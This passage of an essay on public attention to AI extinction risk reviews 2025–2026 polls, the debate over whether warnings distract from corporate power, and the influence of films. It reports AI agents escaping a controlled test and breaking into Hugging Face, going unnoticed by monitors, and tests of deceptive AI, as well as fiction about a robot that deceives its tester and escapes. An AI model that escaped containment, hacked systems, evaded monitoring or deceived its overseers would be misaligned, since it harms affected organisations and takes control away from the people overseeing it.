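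Several features of the question push the figure up. It had no time limit, so someone who expected disaster in the year 3000 could answer yes. People could choose "somewhat likely" without holding a strong view, and the published results have no column for unsure respondents. Respondents had also just answered more than 20 other questions about AI, including whether they had mistaken something fake for real and whether they could ever fall in love with a chatbot.

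The statement about destruction was also one of five predictions. A majority called each of them likely, though the destruction of humanity drew the least agreement. Sixty-one per cent thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 63 per cent thought it likely that AI would become so intellectually advanced that people could not control it. Those shares add up to 124 per cent, so at least 24 per cent of respondents must have called both likely, although the two are very hard to reconcile. Many people seem to agree with whatever prediction about AI a pollster gives them.

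Other wordings produce very different results. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), respondents picked up to three likely causes of extinction from a list, and AI came fifth, behind nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and asteroids. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reported a poll on whether AI would make humanity extinct. Only 6 per cent of voters in that poll put AI among their two most important issues.

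| Question | Who and when | Alarmed answers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which (up to three) are the likeliest causes of human extinction? | Americans, August 2025 | 16% | YouGov |
| Is humanity likely to go extinct because of AI? | American voters, May–June 2026 | 27% | Jain |
| Are you concerned that AI will end the human race? | Americans, June 2025 | 43% | YouGov |
| Is AI likely to destroy humanity at some point? | Americans, October 2025 | 53% | Yahoo/YouGov |
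| Are you concerned that AI could pose a threat to humanity? | Britons, December 2025 | 75% | YouGov |

The share is higher when the answer is easier to give. People who choose AI from a list have to leave something else out, but they can be concerned that AI "could pose a threat" while thinking the threat very small. The 53 per cent is therefore good evidence that most Americans no longer found the idea absurd, but poor evidence that most expected it to happen.

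### The charge of distraction

Some critics thought that talk of extinction helped AI companies. El Louadi (2025) argues in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that *AI 2027* and Yudkowsky and Soares's book drew attention away from the concentration of economic and computing power in a few firms. He draws on Meredith Whittaker of the Signal Foundation and Shoshana Zuboff, who coined the phrase "surveillance capitalism" for businesses that profit from data about people's behaviour. In his view, this distraction diverts money and political effort to a danger that nobody has observed, lets the largest firms present themselves as the only credible guardians of safety, and persuades the public to accept present harms as necessary to avoid an apocalypse.

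He supports this by arguing that the danger is unreal. He writes that no AI system had shown sustained self-improvement by November 2025, and that yearly gains on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test for language models, had shrunk from 16.1 points to 3.6 in four years while spending rose sharply. The second point is weak, because scores must rise more slowly as they approach the test's maximum of 100 per cent. The first could go out of date with any new generation of models. Even if he were right on both, that would not show that the warnings had distracted anyone.

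Fear of superintelligence and anger at the companies can support each other. Yudkowsky and Soares wanted governments to stop the companies from building the product they had promised their investors, which would restrict corporate power rather than protect it. *AI 2027* also addresses power more than El Louadi allows, since even in its happier ending a small committee controls the most powerful technology in history. Hoes and Gilardi had already found in experiments that headlines about catastrophe left people just as worried about present harms.

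Concern about catastrophic risk did not seem to distract lawmakers from other harms, either. In the autumn of 2025 California passed a law on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models, a milder successor to SB 1047, and within weeks also became the first state to regulate companion chatbots. Whittaker's underlying complaint still stands, because neither law did much about who owns the computers. But the campaign against the ban on state laws, which included people who feared extinction, dealt the largest technology companies their clearest defeat of the year.

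### Which complaint moved the polls?

Pew Research Center's best-known measure of concern about AI hardly changed in 2025. In June, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 37 per cent in 2021, 52 per cent in 2023 and 52 per cent in June 2026. But Republicans and Democrats converged. According to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025), concern had fallen by nine points among Republicans since 2023 and risen from 46 to 51 per cent among Democrats. The change of president may explain part of this, since Republicans were now much more likely than Democrats to trust the United States to regulate AI.

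The evidence for a revival in 2025 comes mainly from YouGov, which found that the share of Americans expecting AI to harm society rose from 34 per cent in December 2024 to 40 per cent in March and 47 per cent at the end of June. The share concerned that AI would end the human race rose from 37 to 43 per cent between March and June, still slightly below its level in April 2023. YouGov recruits volunteers, whereas Pew draws a larger random sample, so the lack of change in Pew's results is a reason for caution. Pew and YouGov also asked different questions, and a person can feel as mixed about AI as before while becoming more pessimistic about where it will lead.

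Several events often used to explain the rise YouGov measured came too late to have caused it. YouGov finished its June survey on the 30th, a day before the Senate vote and months before the book and the October statement. *AI 2027* and the tests of deceptive behaviour came early enough to have contributed. But six per cent of American adults is about 16 million people, many times the scenario's worldwide readership, so the scenario could have caused a rise that large only through news coverage and conversation.

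Fear for one's own job did not cause the rise either. Thirty-five per cent of workers worried about losing their job or hours to AI, the same as in 2023, and the share who expected AI to reduce jobs in their industry had fallen from 48 to 31 per cent in ten months. Strong concern about deepfakes, dependence on technology, lost creativity and less time spent face to face each grew by about five points between March and June, and distrust of AI's accuracy grew by seven. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) found similar unease. Half of Americans expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, and 5 per cent expected it to make them better.

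Everyday dislike of the technology therefore probably did more than the argument about superintelligence to turn opinion against AI in the first half of the year. Concern about extinction rose about as much as these other worries, so the increase may largely reflect people who had come to dislike AI and were answering every question more negatively. There is better evidence that the superintelligence argument reached new people in the share who wrote "AI", unprompted, as a possible cause of human extinction. That share rose from 15 to 24 per cent between April 2024 and December 2025, and people who merely dislike chatbots have little reason to give that answer.

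Americans later became more pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs. In April 2025, 56 per cent expected AI to reduce the number of job opportunities, and by March 2026, 70 per cent did (Quinnipiac University, 2026). Over the same period, the share who thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44 to 55 per cent.

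## Why did attention reach new heights in 2026?

In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, complained that people had turned from AI's dangers to its opportunities. He thought talk of doom had peaked in 2023 and 2024, often in language that reminded him of religion or science fiction. Yet we were "considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023", he wrote in an essay that SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. Eight months later the American president was calling such dangers a hoax, and most Americans said they were following the news about them.

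### Warnings from January to August

In February the safety researcher Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic with a letter that Global News called cryptic (*Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the 'world is in peril'*). AI was one of several connected crises that worried him. In early June Anthropic called on developers to slow or suspend their work, according to The Times of Israel (*Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*). Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello (*Policy on the AI Exponential*).

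In July OpenAI's agents left a controlled test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. Later that month Sam Altman said that developers might have to slow down voluntarily so that society could catch up. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, signed a letter asking the American government to support tools for pacing AI development. In early August the government set up a voluntary security review for advanced models.

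Americans' unprompted awareness of the danger rose ten points between December and August, so September's warnings could not have caused the increase. The surveys do not show how much of it came after the break-in.

### From Coxon's resignation to Trump's reply

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. Harici's *Researcher quits Anthropic and warns AI firms gamble with lives* (2026) reproduces his post, in which he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He also described future systems that could "hack anything", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026),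 and wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still held shares in OpenAI. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but he feared that the pressure to race would make it do so later. His accusation was therefore less specific than Jan Leike's complaint about OpenAI in 2024.

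The reply from Evan Hubinger, who led alignment research at Anthropic, startled some people more than the resignation had. In the reply, which Newport quotes in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He personally put the chance at more than 10 per cent within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. His colleague Samuel Marks added that senior employees were generally more concerned than junior ones. Hubinger's estimate was not unusually high, since Geoffrey Hinton had put the odds of a catastrophe at 10 to 20 per cent. But Hinton had left Google before he spoke freely, while Hubinger was talking about his current employer's work.

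In *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, Amodei (2026) called on companies to improve their models more slowly. He wrote that AI had begun to help build its own successors and that progress had sped up drastically since about that summer. The break-in at Hugging Face also alarmed him. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable group of agents might be able to take over the entire internet.

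Amodei thought the pause proposed in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He compared such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But researchers were learning a great deal from current models about what could go wrong, so he believed that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

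Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each leading company, with access like an employee's. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of development, and their governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators. The rest depended on other companies and governments. Amodei stressed that limiting the pace did not mean an end to training new models.

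Elon Musk and Altman agreed with Amodei the same day (Murphy 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). "Dario is right," Musk wrote. Altman promised similar outside oversight of OpenAI and asked the government to help with international coordination.

President Trump replied on 13 September, telling reporters at his golf course in Ireland that "very negative forces" were raising fears about things that would not happen. The next day he posted that the idea of AI destroying humanity was "a HOAX", and that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) also quotes him as saying that only China was happy about the campaign against AI and data centres. That Monday he phoned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who was recording a podcast and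 put him on speaker. The two agreed that people were too alarmed. Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026) reports that a week later Trump was still mocking the warnings and promising to speed up.

### How the events reinforced one another

The break-in gave the warnings a real example. Amodei conceded that it hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, though Hugging Face had to rebuild about a third of its infrastructure. He thought it mattered because more capable agents behaving the same way could cause a catastrophe. That made the break-in a clearer signal event than Sydney, which had misbehaved only in conversation.

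Coxon then connected the break-in to people's own lives. He called it a warning flare, and his story was easy to retell. He was a young man who had given up a job and a fortune because he thought his colleagues might get everyone killed. A company can usually dismiss a departing critic as mistaken or bitter, but Hubinger and Marks made that difficult within a day or so. By the weekend, anyone who doubted Coxon's fears also had to explain why the head of Anthropic wanted to slow down.

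The quarrel with Trump led political reporters, as well as technology reporters, to cover AI risk. IT Brief New Zealand's *Why is everyone talking about AI and the end of the world?* (2026), an explainer from the broadcaster RNZ, appeared two days after his posts and described a debate "from the White House on down". The story also moved quickly between Hilgartner and Bosk's arenas. A post on X led to public statements by Anthropic's staff, and within two days senators were commenting on it.

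Some sceptics spread the story too. Newport, a computer scientist, does not believe that agents based on language models can become superintelligent by themselves. He blamed agents that companies equip with hacking tools and leave unsupervised for days, and argued that the companies could stop building them while losing almost no revenue. He suggested that Congress act. People who disagreed about extinction could therefore share Coxon's anger at the companies.

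Some of that week's events were coincidences. On 14 September, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct under which its AI must never resist correction or shutdown, but The New Daily's *Trump* (2026) reports that the company had been preparing the code for five or six months.

### Why Coxon and not Leike?

Coxon's post had more than 150 million views by 10 September (Forlini, 2026). *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports 6.1 million views for Leike's similar post in 2024 and about a million in two days for Sharma's letter. Views overstate readership, because a view means only that the post appeared on a screen, and one person can account for several. Still, repeat views are unlikely to explain such a wide gap between Coxon's post and the other two.

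Lichtenberg thinks anger about data centres had prepared the audience. Public opinion turned against data centres in polls in February and March 2026, after Hinton and Leike had spoken and at about the time Sharma did. By September, 64 per cent of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos survey said building data centres rapidly was not a good thing. The governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, who had both welcomed the industry, had moved to pause or restrict construction. This anger helps explain why politicians from both parties responded so quickly to Coxon. It explains less well why people shared a post about extinction, because few opponents of data centres give concerns about AI itself as a reason.

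Lichtenberg also considers an availability cascade, a term from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. People find a claim more plausible the more often they hear it, so they repeat it, and others hear it more often. True warnings can spread this way as easily as false ones, so the size of Coxon's audience is no indication of whether he was right. A cascade can also start by accident, for instance when a popular account shares a post early.

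Luck may well account for part of the difference between Coxon and Sharma, but their warnings were not equivalent. Sharma's letter was vague about AI and came five months before the break-in. Leike's accusation was clear, but he could not point to a comparable failure of control, and his former colleagues did not publicly put a number on the chance of extinction. Coxon had both kinds of support, so his case cannot show which mattered more.

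### Why the break-in became bigger news in September

Journalists around the world had covered the break-in in July, but the argument that followed was mostly within the industry. In *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, Perrigo (2026) describes how the argument turned within days into a dispute about models that anyone can download. Some people feared that such models would soon be able to carry out similar attacks. Nvidia and dozens of other companies formed an alliance to build open-source security tools, and many of them urged the government not to ban downloadable models. A casual reader could have taken this for a technical quarrel about cyber security.

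A month later, on 26 August, OpenAI published its own report and admitted that it had noticed trouble in late May and let the test continue, according to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). This made the accident look more like negligence. By 30 August, a plain-English version by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel was spreading widely. It described "secret AI civilizations" that rose and fell inside OpenAI while the staff failed to notice.

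Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, objected to Patel's retelling. The neuroscientist Anil Seth also objected, although he agreed that the agents had done "unexpectedly bad things". Patel's version still gave people without technical training a story they could follow. When Coxon resigned nine days later, the public already had an official admission and a popular account of the break-in, and he told them what he thought it meant for their survival.

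The disclosures continued after his resignation. On 25 September OpenAI said that its models had also affected websites run by governments and universities, and that it had notified dozens of organisations (Marcus, 2026, *OpenAI's security fiasco explodes*). Four days later the *New York Times* revealed that two OpenAI employees had warned executives about poor monitoring months before the break-in, and that the executives had ignored them (summary reproduced in Marcus, 2026, *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*). New facts about the 2024 resignations at OpenAI had stopped emerging within weeks, but in 2026 they kept emerging, and each made the July break-in look more serious. A monthly count of articles would show how much attention each disclosure added.

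### What Americans told pollsters

Several organisations polled Americans in the two and a half weeks after Amodei's essay. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a survey by Public First for *Politico*. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports a four-day Reuters/Ipsos poll. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) came out on 30 September.

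| Question, in brief | Poll | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| How great is the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity? | *Politico*, 13–15 September, 2,064 adults (The Express Tribune) | Almost certain 17%, significant 20%, moderate 26% |
| Is AI "good enough", so that development should pause, or should it continue? | *Politico*, same survey | Pause 48%, continue 31% |
| Would slower development be good or bad? | Reuters/Ipsos, 17–20 September, 1,277 adults (Reuters) | Good 55%, bad 13% |
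| Is safe development or a lead over other countries more important? | Reuters/Ipsos, same survey | Safety 73%, lead 23% |
| Are you concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival? | Quinnipiac University Poll, published 30 September, American adults | Very 38%, somewhat 35% |
| What should American AI companies do? | Quinnipiac University Poll, same survey | Stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated 30%, slow down 47% |

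Support for a halt depends on the alternatives offered. Nearly half of respondents chose a pause when the only other choice was to continue, but only 30 per cent wanted companies to stop when slowing down was also an option. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, likewise found that Americans wanted to slow development without stopping it. Most also worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

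The most dramatic figure, 73 per cent concerned about human survival, is partly due to the words "could potentially" in the question. About as many people gave worried answers to a similar British question in December 2025, before any of these events. *Politico* asked people to judge the size of the risk, and the 37 per cent who chose "significant" or "almost certain" are a better guide to how many were seriously alarmed.

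Even after the break-in, Quinnipiac found that 52 per cent of respondents were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, while 33 per cent were more concerned about autonomous agents.

The September surge was clearer in attention than in general concern about AI. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69 per cent said they had followed the news about major AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight. People tend to exaggerate how closely they follow the news, but the figure is very high for what had been mainly a specialist subject. Yet Quinnipiac found that 53 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, almost unchanged from 55 per cent in March. The share who told Reuters/Ipsos that AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36 per cent in August to 39 per cent, the highest since the pollster began asking in March. But the margin of error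 on a change between two polls of that size is about four points, so the rise could be due to chance.

The warnings may have changed what people expected of future AI without changing their opinion of the AI they already used. Alternatively, people who had long disliked AI may have started paying attention to one more reason to dislike it. The September polls cannot separate these explanations, because most of their questions about catastrophe and pace were not exact repeats of earlier ones.

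Trump's dismissal may have affected his supporters. In *Politico*'s poll, 60 per cent of his voters saw at least a moderate risk to humanity, compared with 70 per cent of Kamala Harris's voters. The gap was wider in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), a survey for *The Economist* from 18 to 21 September. In that survey, 53 per cent of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45 per cent of independents and 29 per cent of Republicans. In 2025, Pew had found Republicans and Democrats equally concerned about AI in daily life. The polls' questions differ too much to prove that Trump reopened the partisan gap, but he had given Republicans a reason to see the warnings as an attack on their side.

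People could take the warnings seriously without trusting the companies. In a Quinnipiac poll, three-quarters of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. But in a *Politico* poll, half of respondents thought that those who warned of human extinction meant it, and only 26 per cent thought the warnings were marketing.

### From senators to Shenzhen

Within about two days of Coxon's post, Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", a year after he sponsored the attempt to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models.

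Bernie Sanders was already working on a bill to pause AI development, and in September he and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill went further than most Americans wanted, judging by Quinnipiac's figures, and it did not become law. In November Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

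Trump's government was less dismissive of AI risk in its dealings with China than he was on social media. When he called the danger a hoax, officials were already planning talks with China about it, and Xi Jinping was due in Washington the following week. After the two presidents met, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for handling incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). They discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reported in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Because the planning began before Trump's posts, the talks were at most partly a response to the public alarm.

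At the end of September, Trump also proposed a deal with the heads of technology companies, and a voluntary safety pledge followed. In *The AI Narrative Has Shifted*, Battelle (2026) ridiculed such commitments as a "pinky promise".

### October and November

The story was still growing in early October. Battelle wrote on 7 October that it was "building toward a frenzied crescendo", and linked to a Reuters report that OpenAI had alerted more than 100 groups to the activity of its agents. But as in 2023, the news also covered AI products and money, not just extinction. Battelle's list of the month's biggest AI stories included new personal assistants from OpenAI and Meta, the growing wealth of AI billionaires and predictions of an economic crash.

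By 25 October, Higgins (2026) was writing in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* that the panic's damage was "already done". He argued that OpenAI had failed to restrict its agents properly and that commentators had too readily accepted the industry's stories about the agents' power. Even if he is right about the cause, the failure to restrict the agents still matters to anyone who worries about control.

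Politicians were still raising the subject in early December, when Sanders called AI a national emergency in the Senate, according to Newsweek's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026). It is less certain that the public was still paying attention, because all the September polls cited here came out within about three weeks of Coxon's resignation, when interest was probably near its peak. Repeating the Reuters/Ipsos questions would be a good test. If attention had faded while concern lasted, far fewer than 69 per cent would say they were following the companies' warnings, but about 39 per cent would still say that AI was harming society.

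## Do films and television raise attention to AI risk?

Films about dangerous machines draw far larger audiences than open letters do, but none seems to have started a wave of attention to AI risk by itself since 2014. A film can still contribute by leading people to look the subject up or read about it in a review, giving journalists a reason to write about it, leaving people with images they use to understand later events, or reaching someone with the power to act.

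### From the cinema to the White House

Film reviews bring warnings about AI to people who would never read a book on it. *AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review* reports that some people working on AI risk think "their kids won't see high school", and includes an apology for bringing this up in a film review.

A film apparently doesn't have to be popular to be a useful occasion for a warning about AI. Stephen Hawking and his co-authors used *Transcendence*, in which a dying scientist uploads his mind to a computer, as the occasion for their article of May 2014. Critics disliked the film, and it took only about $100 million worldwide, roughly what it had cost to make.

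Elon Musk mentioned *The Terminator* when he told CNBC in June 2014 why AI worried him. Ten years later Sam Altman greeted OpenAI's new voice assistant with the word "her", the title of a 2013 film in which a man falls in love with an operating system voiced by Scarlett Johansson. The reference made Johansson's complaint about the assistant easy to understand, but it had nothing to do with losing control of AI.

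*Ex Machina* opened in Britain on 21 January 2015, ten days after the Future of Life Institute's first open letter. In the film, a robot wins the sympathy of the programmer testing it, then escapes and leaves him locked in. The plot resembles Nick Bostrom's argument that a machine might behave well until it no longer needs to. The film took about $37 million at the box office, however, and journalists continued to write about killer robots.

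The Future of Life Institute and Stuart Russell made the short film *Slaughterbots* to influence diplomats and showed it at a United Nations meeting in Geneva in November 2017. In the film, tiny drones recognise people's faces and kill them, including a group of students. Millions of people watched it online, but by the end of the decade there was still no treaty banning such weapons.

In the best-known case of a film reaching a decision-maker, President Joe Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning* at Camp David in 2023. The villain is a rogue AI that sinks a submarine and kills its crew in the opening minutes. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, watched it with him and said that if Biden "hadn't already been concerned about what could go wrong with AI", he saw plenty more to worry about (Fortune, 2023). Two days after publishing that remark, Fortune wrote that the film had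 "helped inspire" Biden's executive order on AI. Reed's remark doesn't support that, because it implies that Biden was already worried. The Independent reports that Biden also discussed AI at two meetings with his science advisers and two cabinet meetings. He had met the heads of AI companies in May, two months before the film opened.

### Audiences for television and documentaries

Television showed dangerous machines to large audiences during the years when existential risk took up a shrinking share of AI coverage. *Westworld*, a series about robots that rebel against the owners and visitors of a theme park, began in 2016. Its first season drew about 12 million American viewers an episode, counting repeats and streaming. HBO cancelled it in November 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT came out.

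*Black Mirror*, a British series that began in 2011, tells separate stories about technology going wrong. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) cite evidence in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that it has influenced how people discuss technology. Many episodes are about surveillance, social media or digital copies of people, so the series may have influenced discussion of those dangers more than discussion of extinction.

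*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* dealt with extinction directly, but its cinema audience was small. In the film, co-director Daniel Roher, about to become a father, asks AI executives, researchers and critics what kind of world his child will live in. It opened in 786 American cinemas on 27 March 2026 and took $646,020 in its first weekend. Its American total after two weeks was $1,271,825, according to The Numbers. At about $12 a ticket, that is just over 100,000 people, far fewer than visited the *AI 2027* website.

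After a screening of *The AI Doc* in May, a panel at Dartmouth College talked less about superintelligence than about how society uses and regulates AI and who benefits, according to Dartmouth's *AI's Future Depends on Today's Choices* (2026).

The film had a second chance to draw attention in September. On the 15th, a week after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026) announced that hundreds of millions of people could now watch it. The centre, whose co-founders appear in the film, asked supporters to share it with five people and host screenings.

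*The AI Doc* did not make Netflix's global top ten for English-language films that week, even though AI risk was all over the news. The tenth-placed film, *Shrek* (2001), had 2.2 million views, according to The Futon Critic's *Netflix Top 10* (2026). Netflix calculates views by dividing the hours watched by the film's length. *The AI Doc* was also missing from The Futon Critic's list for the next week, when the tenth-placed film had 2.5 million views. These lists somewhat understate its audience, because the film is not available on Netflix in every country, according to Netflix's *The AI Doc* page, and people could also watch it on Amazon or YouTube.

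The news did give journalists a reason to cover the film more than six months after it opened. In October, Roher and Tristan Harris, one of the centre's co-founders, were guests on an American news programme, which introduced the film by mentioning the AI-driven hacks since its release (Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026)).

Other documentaries of 2026 took different approaches. *Deepfaking Sam Altman* relies on a digital double of OpenAI's chief executive and had played in a few cinemas by March (Fortune, 2026). Valerie Veatch's *Ghost in the Machine* is sceptical of the industry's claims, and its publicity quotes a reviewer who thought it could "burst the 'AI' bubble". A viewer who saw it after *The AI Doc* might leave less worried about superintelligence.

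### What nuclear and climate films changed

About 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack on Kansas, when ABC broadcast it on 20 November 1983. Pollsters who questioned people before and after the broadcast found little change in their views on nuclear policy, perhaps because most viewers already thought nuclear war would be terrible. President Ronald Reagan, who had seen the film a month before the broadcast, wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed". In 1987 he signed a treaty eliminating a whole class of nuclear missiles, but he had wanted to reduce nuclear arsenals before he saw the film.

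Trippenbach and colleagues nevertheless count *The Day After* among the films that mobilised the public. They argue that nuclear war was easy to imagine in 1983 because everyone knew pictures of Hiroshima and millions of people remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. People have no such memories of AI escaping human control, so even if a nuclear film mobilised the public, an AI film might not.

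Researchers learned more from *The Day After Tomorrow*, a 2004 disaster film in which global warming brings on an ice age within days. In an essay also called *The Day After Tomorrow*, the Yale researcher Anthony Leiserowitz describes national surveys he ran before and after the film's release. Of people who had seen the film, 83 per cent were concerned about global warming, compared with 72 per cent of those who had not. Viewers were still more worried after he accounted for their politics and background, though people who choose to see such a film may differ from others in ways that a survey misses.

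Leiserowitz concludes that a film can have an effect "at scale". But only about a tenth of Americans saw this film in a cinema, so even if it caused the whole 11-point gap, it would have raised concern across the country by only about one point.

That calculation leaves out people who only read about the film. *The Long Melt* (2015) reports that the film generated more than ten times as much news coverage as the 2001 report of the United Nations' climate panel. Visits to websites about global warming also rose, from ten days before the release to 19 days after it. Some organisations missed the first part of this rise because they launched their sites on the day the film opened.

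Two studies questioned the same people before and after they saw the film, which is a better way to isolate its effect. In *Does tomorrow ever come?*, Lowe, Brown and colleagues (2006) surveyed 301 filmgoers in Norwich, England. Average concern about climate change rose from 4.20 to 4.39 on a five-point scale. About 26 per cent became more concerned and 12 per cent less. Concern about radioactive waste and the loss of species also rose, though the film was about neither. But people thought they were slightly less likely to experience climate change in their lifetime.

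The German results were similar. For *Double Impact*, Reusswig, Schwarzkopf and Pohlenz (2004) questioned 1,118 filmgoers in six cities and telephoned 149 of them about four weeks later. Of the 99 whose answers on probability they could compare, 48 gave climate change the highest probability before the film, 30 straight afterwards and 33 a month later. Most viewers thought the film exaggerated a true story. The researchers suggest that viewers became less sure what to expect because they had expected slow warming and saw a sudden ice age. But viewers were no less willing to support action, and 82 per cent thought the film's main message was that people should try everything to avoid climate change.

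The increase in concern may have faded sooner than the doubt. Lowe and colleagues held discussions with 11 of the Norwich filmgoers a month later, and many said that everyday matters had soon replaced their worry. Several had nevertheless started to recycle more or look for information. Eleven people are too few to measure how quickly concern fades.

*An Inconvenient Truth*, Al Gore's 2006 documentary, was closer in form to *The AI Doc*. In the studies reviewed by The Conversation, viewers knew more about the causes of global warming and were more willing to reduce their emissions, but a survey a month later found little change in their behaviour. Purchases of carbon offsets, which pay for emissions cuts elsewhere, rose by 50 per cent in areas where the film played. The rise lasted about two months, and there is little evidence that the buyers purchased more a year later.

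National opinion moved in the same direction. Gallup's *Did Hollywood's Glare Heat Up Public Concern About Global Warming?* (2007) reports that the share of Americans who worried a great deal about global warming rose from 36 to 41 per cent between March 2006 and March 2007. The film came out between the two polls, but so did a major scientific report on the climate. By 2010, when unemployment was high, the share had fallen to 28 per cent.

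### Science fiction and opinions of AI

In a survey experiment published in 2018, the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter found that Americans who had seen more films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to autonomous weapons. The link was stronger when the questionnaire first reminded people of such films. People may choose films that suit opinions they already hold, so the link alone doesn't prove that the films changed anyone's mind. But the effect of the reminder suggests that an old film can influence opinion again when a news story mentions it.

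Shyam Sundar and two colleagues surveyed 379 adults with an average age of 66, and found that those who could recall more robots from films and television were less anxious about robots. Someone who remembers the friendly robots of *Star Wars* may find a real one less alarming. The survey only covered robots, and people may react differently to stories about software that writes, plans and deceives.

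### Release dates and the waves

If popular films caused waves of attention, the waves should follow the most successful ones. They do not.

| Film | Release | Worldwide takings | Attention to AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Terminator 2* | July 1991 | $520 million | Newspaper coverage of AI was falling |
| *I, Robot* | July 2004 | $350 million | A decade before the first wave |
| *Transcendence* | April 2014 | $100 million | Weeks before the first wave |
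| *Avengers: Age of Ultron* | April 2015 | $1.4 billion | First wave already under way |
| *Terminator: Dark Fate* | October 2019 | $260 million | Between waves |
| *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning* | July 2023 | $570 million | After the extinction statement |
| *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* | May 2025 | $600 million | Concern was rising |
| *The AI Doc* | March 2026 | $1.3 million (United States only) | Months before the September surge |

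*Terminator 2*, in which an AI starts a nuclear war to destroy humanity, earned more than any other film of 1991, yet coverage of AI in the *New York Times* kept falling for years afterwards. In 2024 *Atlas*, a film about an AI that turns on humanity, had about 28 million views in its first weekend on Netflix, but public discussion of extinction from AI remained limited.

The two *Mission: Impossible* films with the same AI villain allow a rough comparison. In YouGov's polls, worry about AI ending the human race was no higher four months after the first film than before it, but rose around the release of the second. However, everyday worries about AI rose about as much in the same months, and a film about an AI seizing nuclear weapons is unlikely to have caused that increase.

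Long production times also make it hard for a fictional film to respond to a wave. *Ex Machina* finished filming in 2013, before Bostrom's book and Hawking's article. *Dead Reckoning* and *M3GAN*, a horror film about a doll with AI, both finished filming in 2021. *M3GAN* opened in American cinemas five weeks after ChatGPT's release. All three films reached cinemas during a wave largely by luck. Studios can respond faster with advertising and sequels, but attention to AI does not guarantee an audience. *M3GAN 2.0* earned about a fifth as much as the original in 2025, while public concern was rising.

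### Do killer robots mislead people?

Many researchers dislike the comparison with science fiction because films tend to give machines feelings and evil intentions. Fortune describes the Entity as sentient, for example, though Bostrom's argument does not depend on sentience. If people think the danger depends on sentience, an expert who says that today's systems are not sentient may seem to have disproved the danger too. Trippenbach and colleagues add that heroes and robot armies can make an AI takeover seem to belong with "superhero villains". Similarly, the National Communication Association notes that when climate campaigners used *The Day After Tomorrow* to publicise global warming, they gave sceptics chances to portray the science as unsound.

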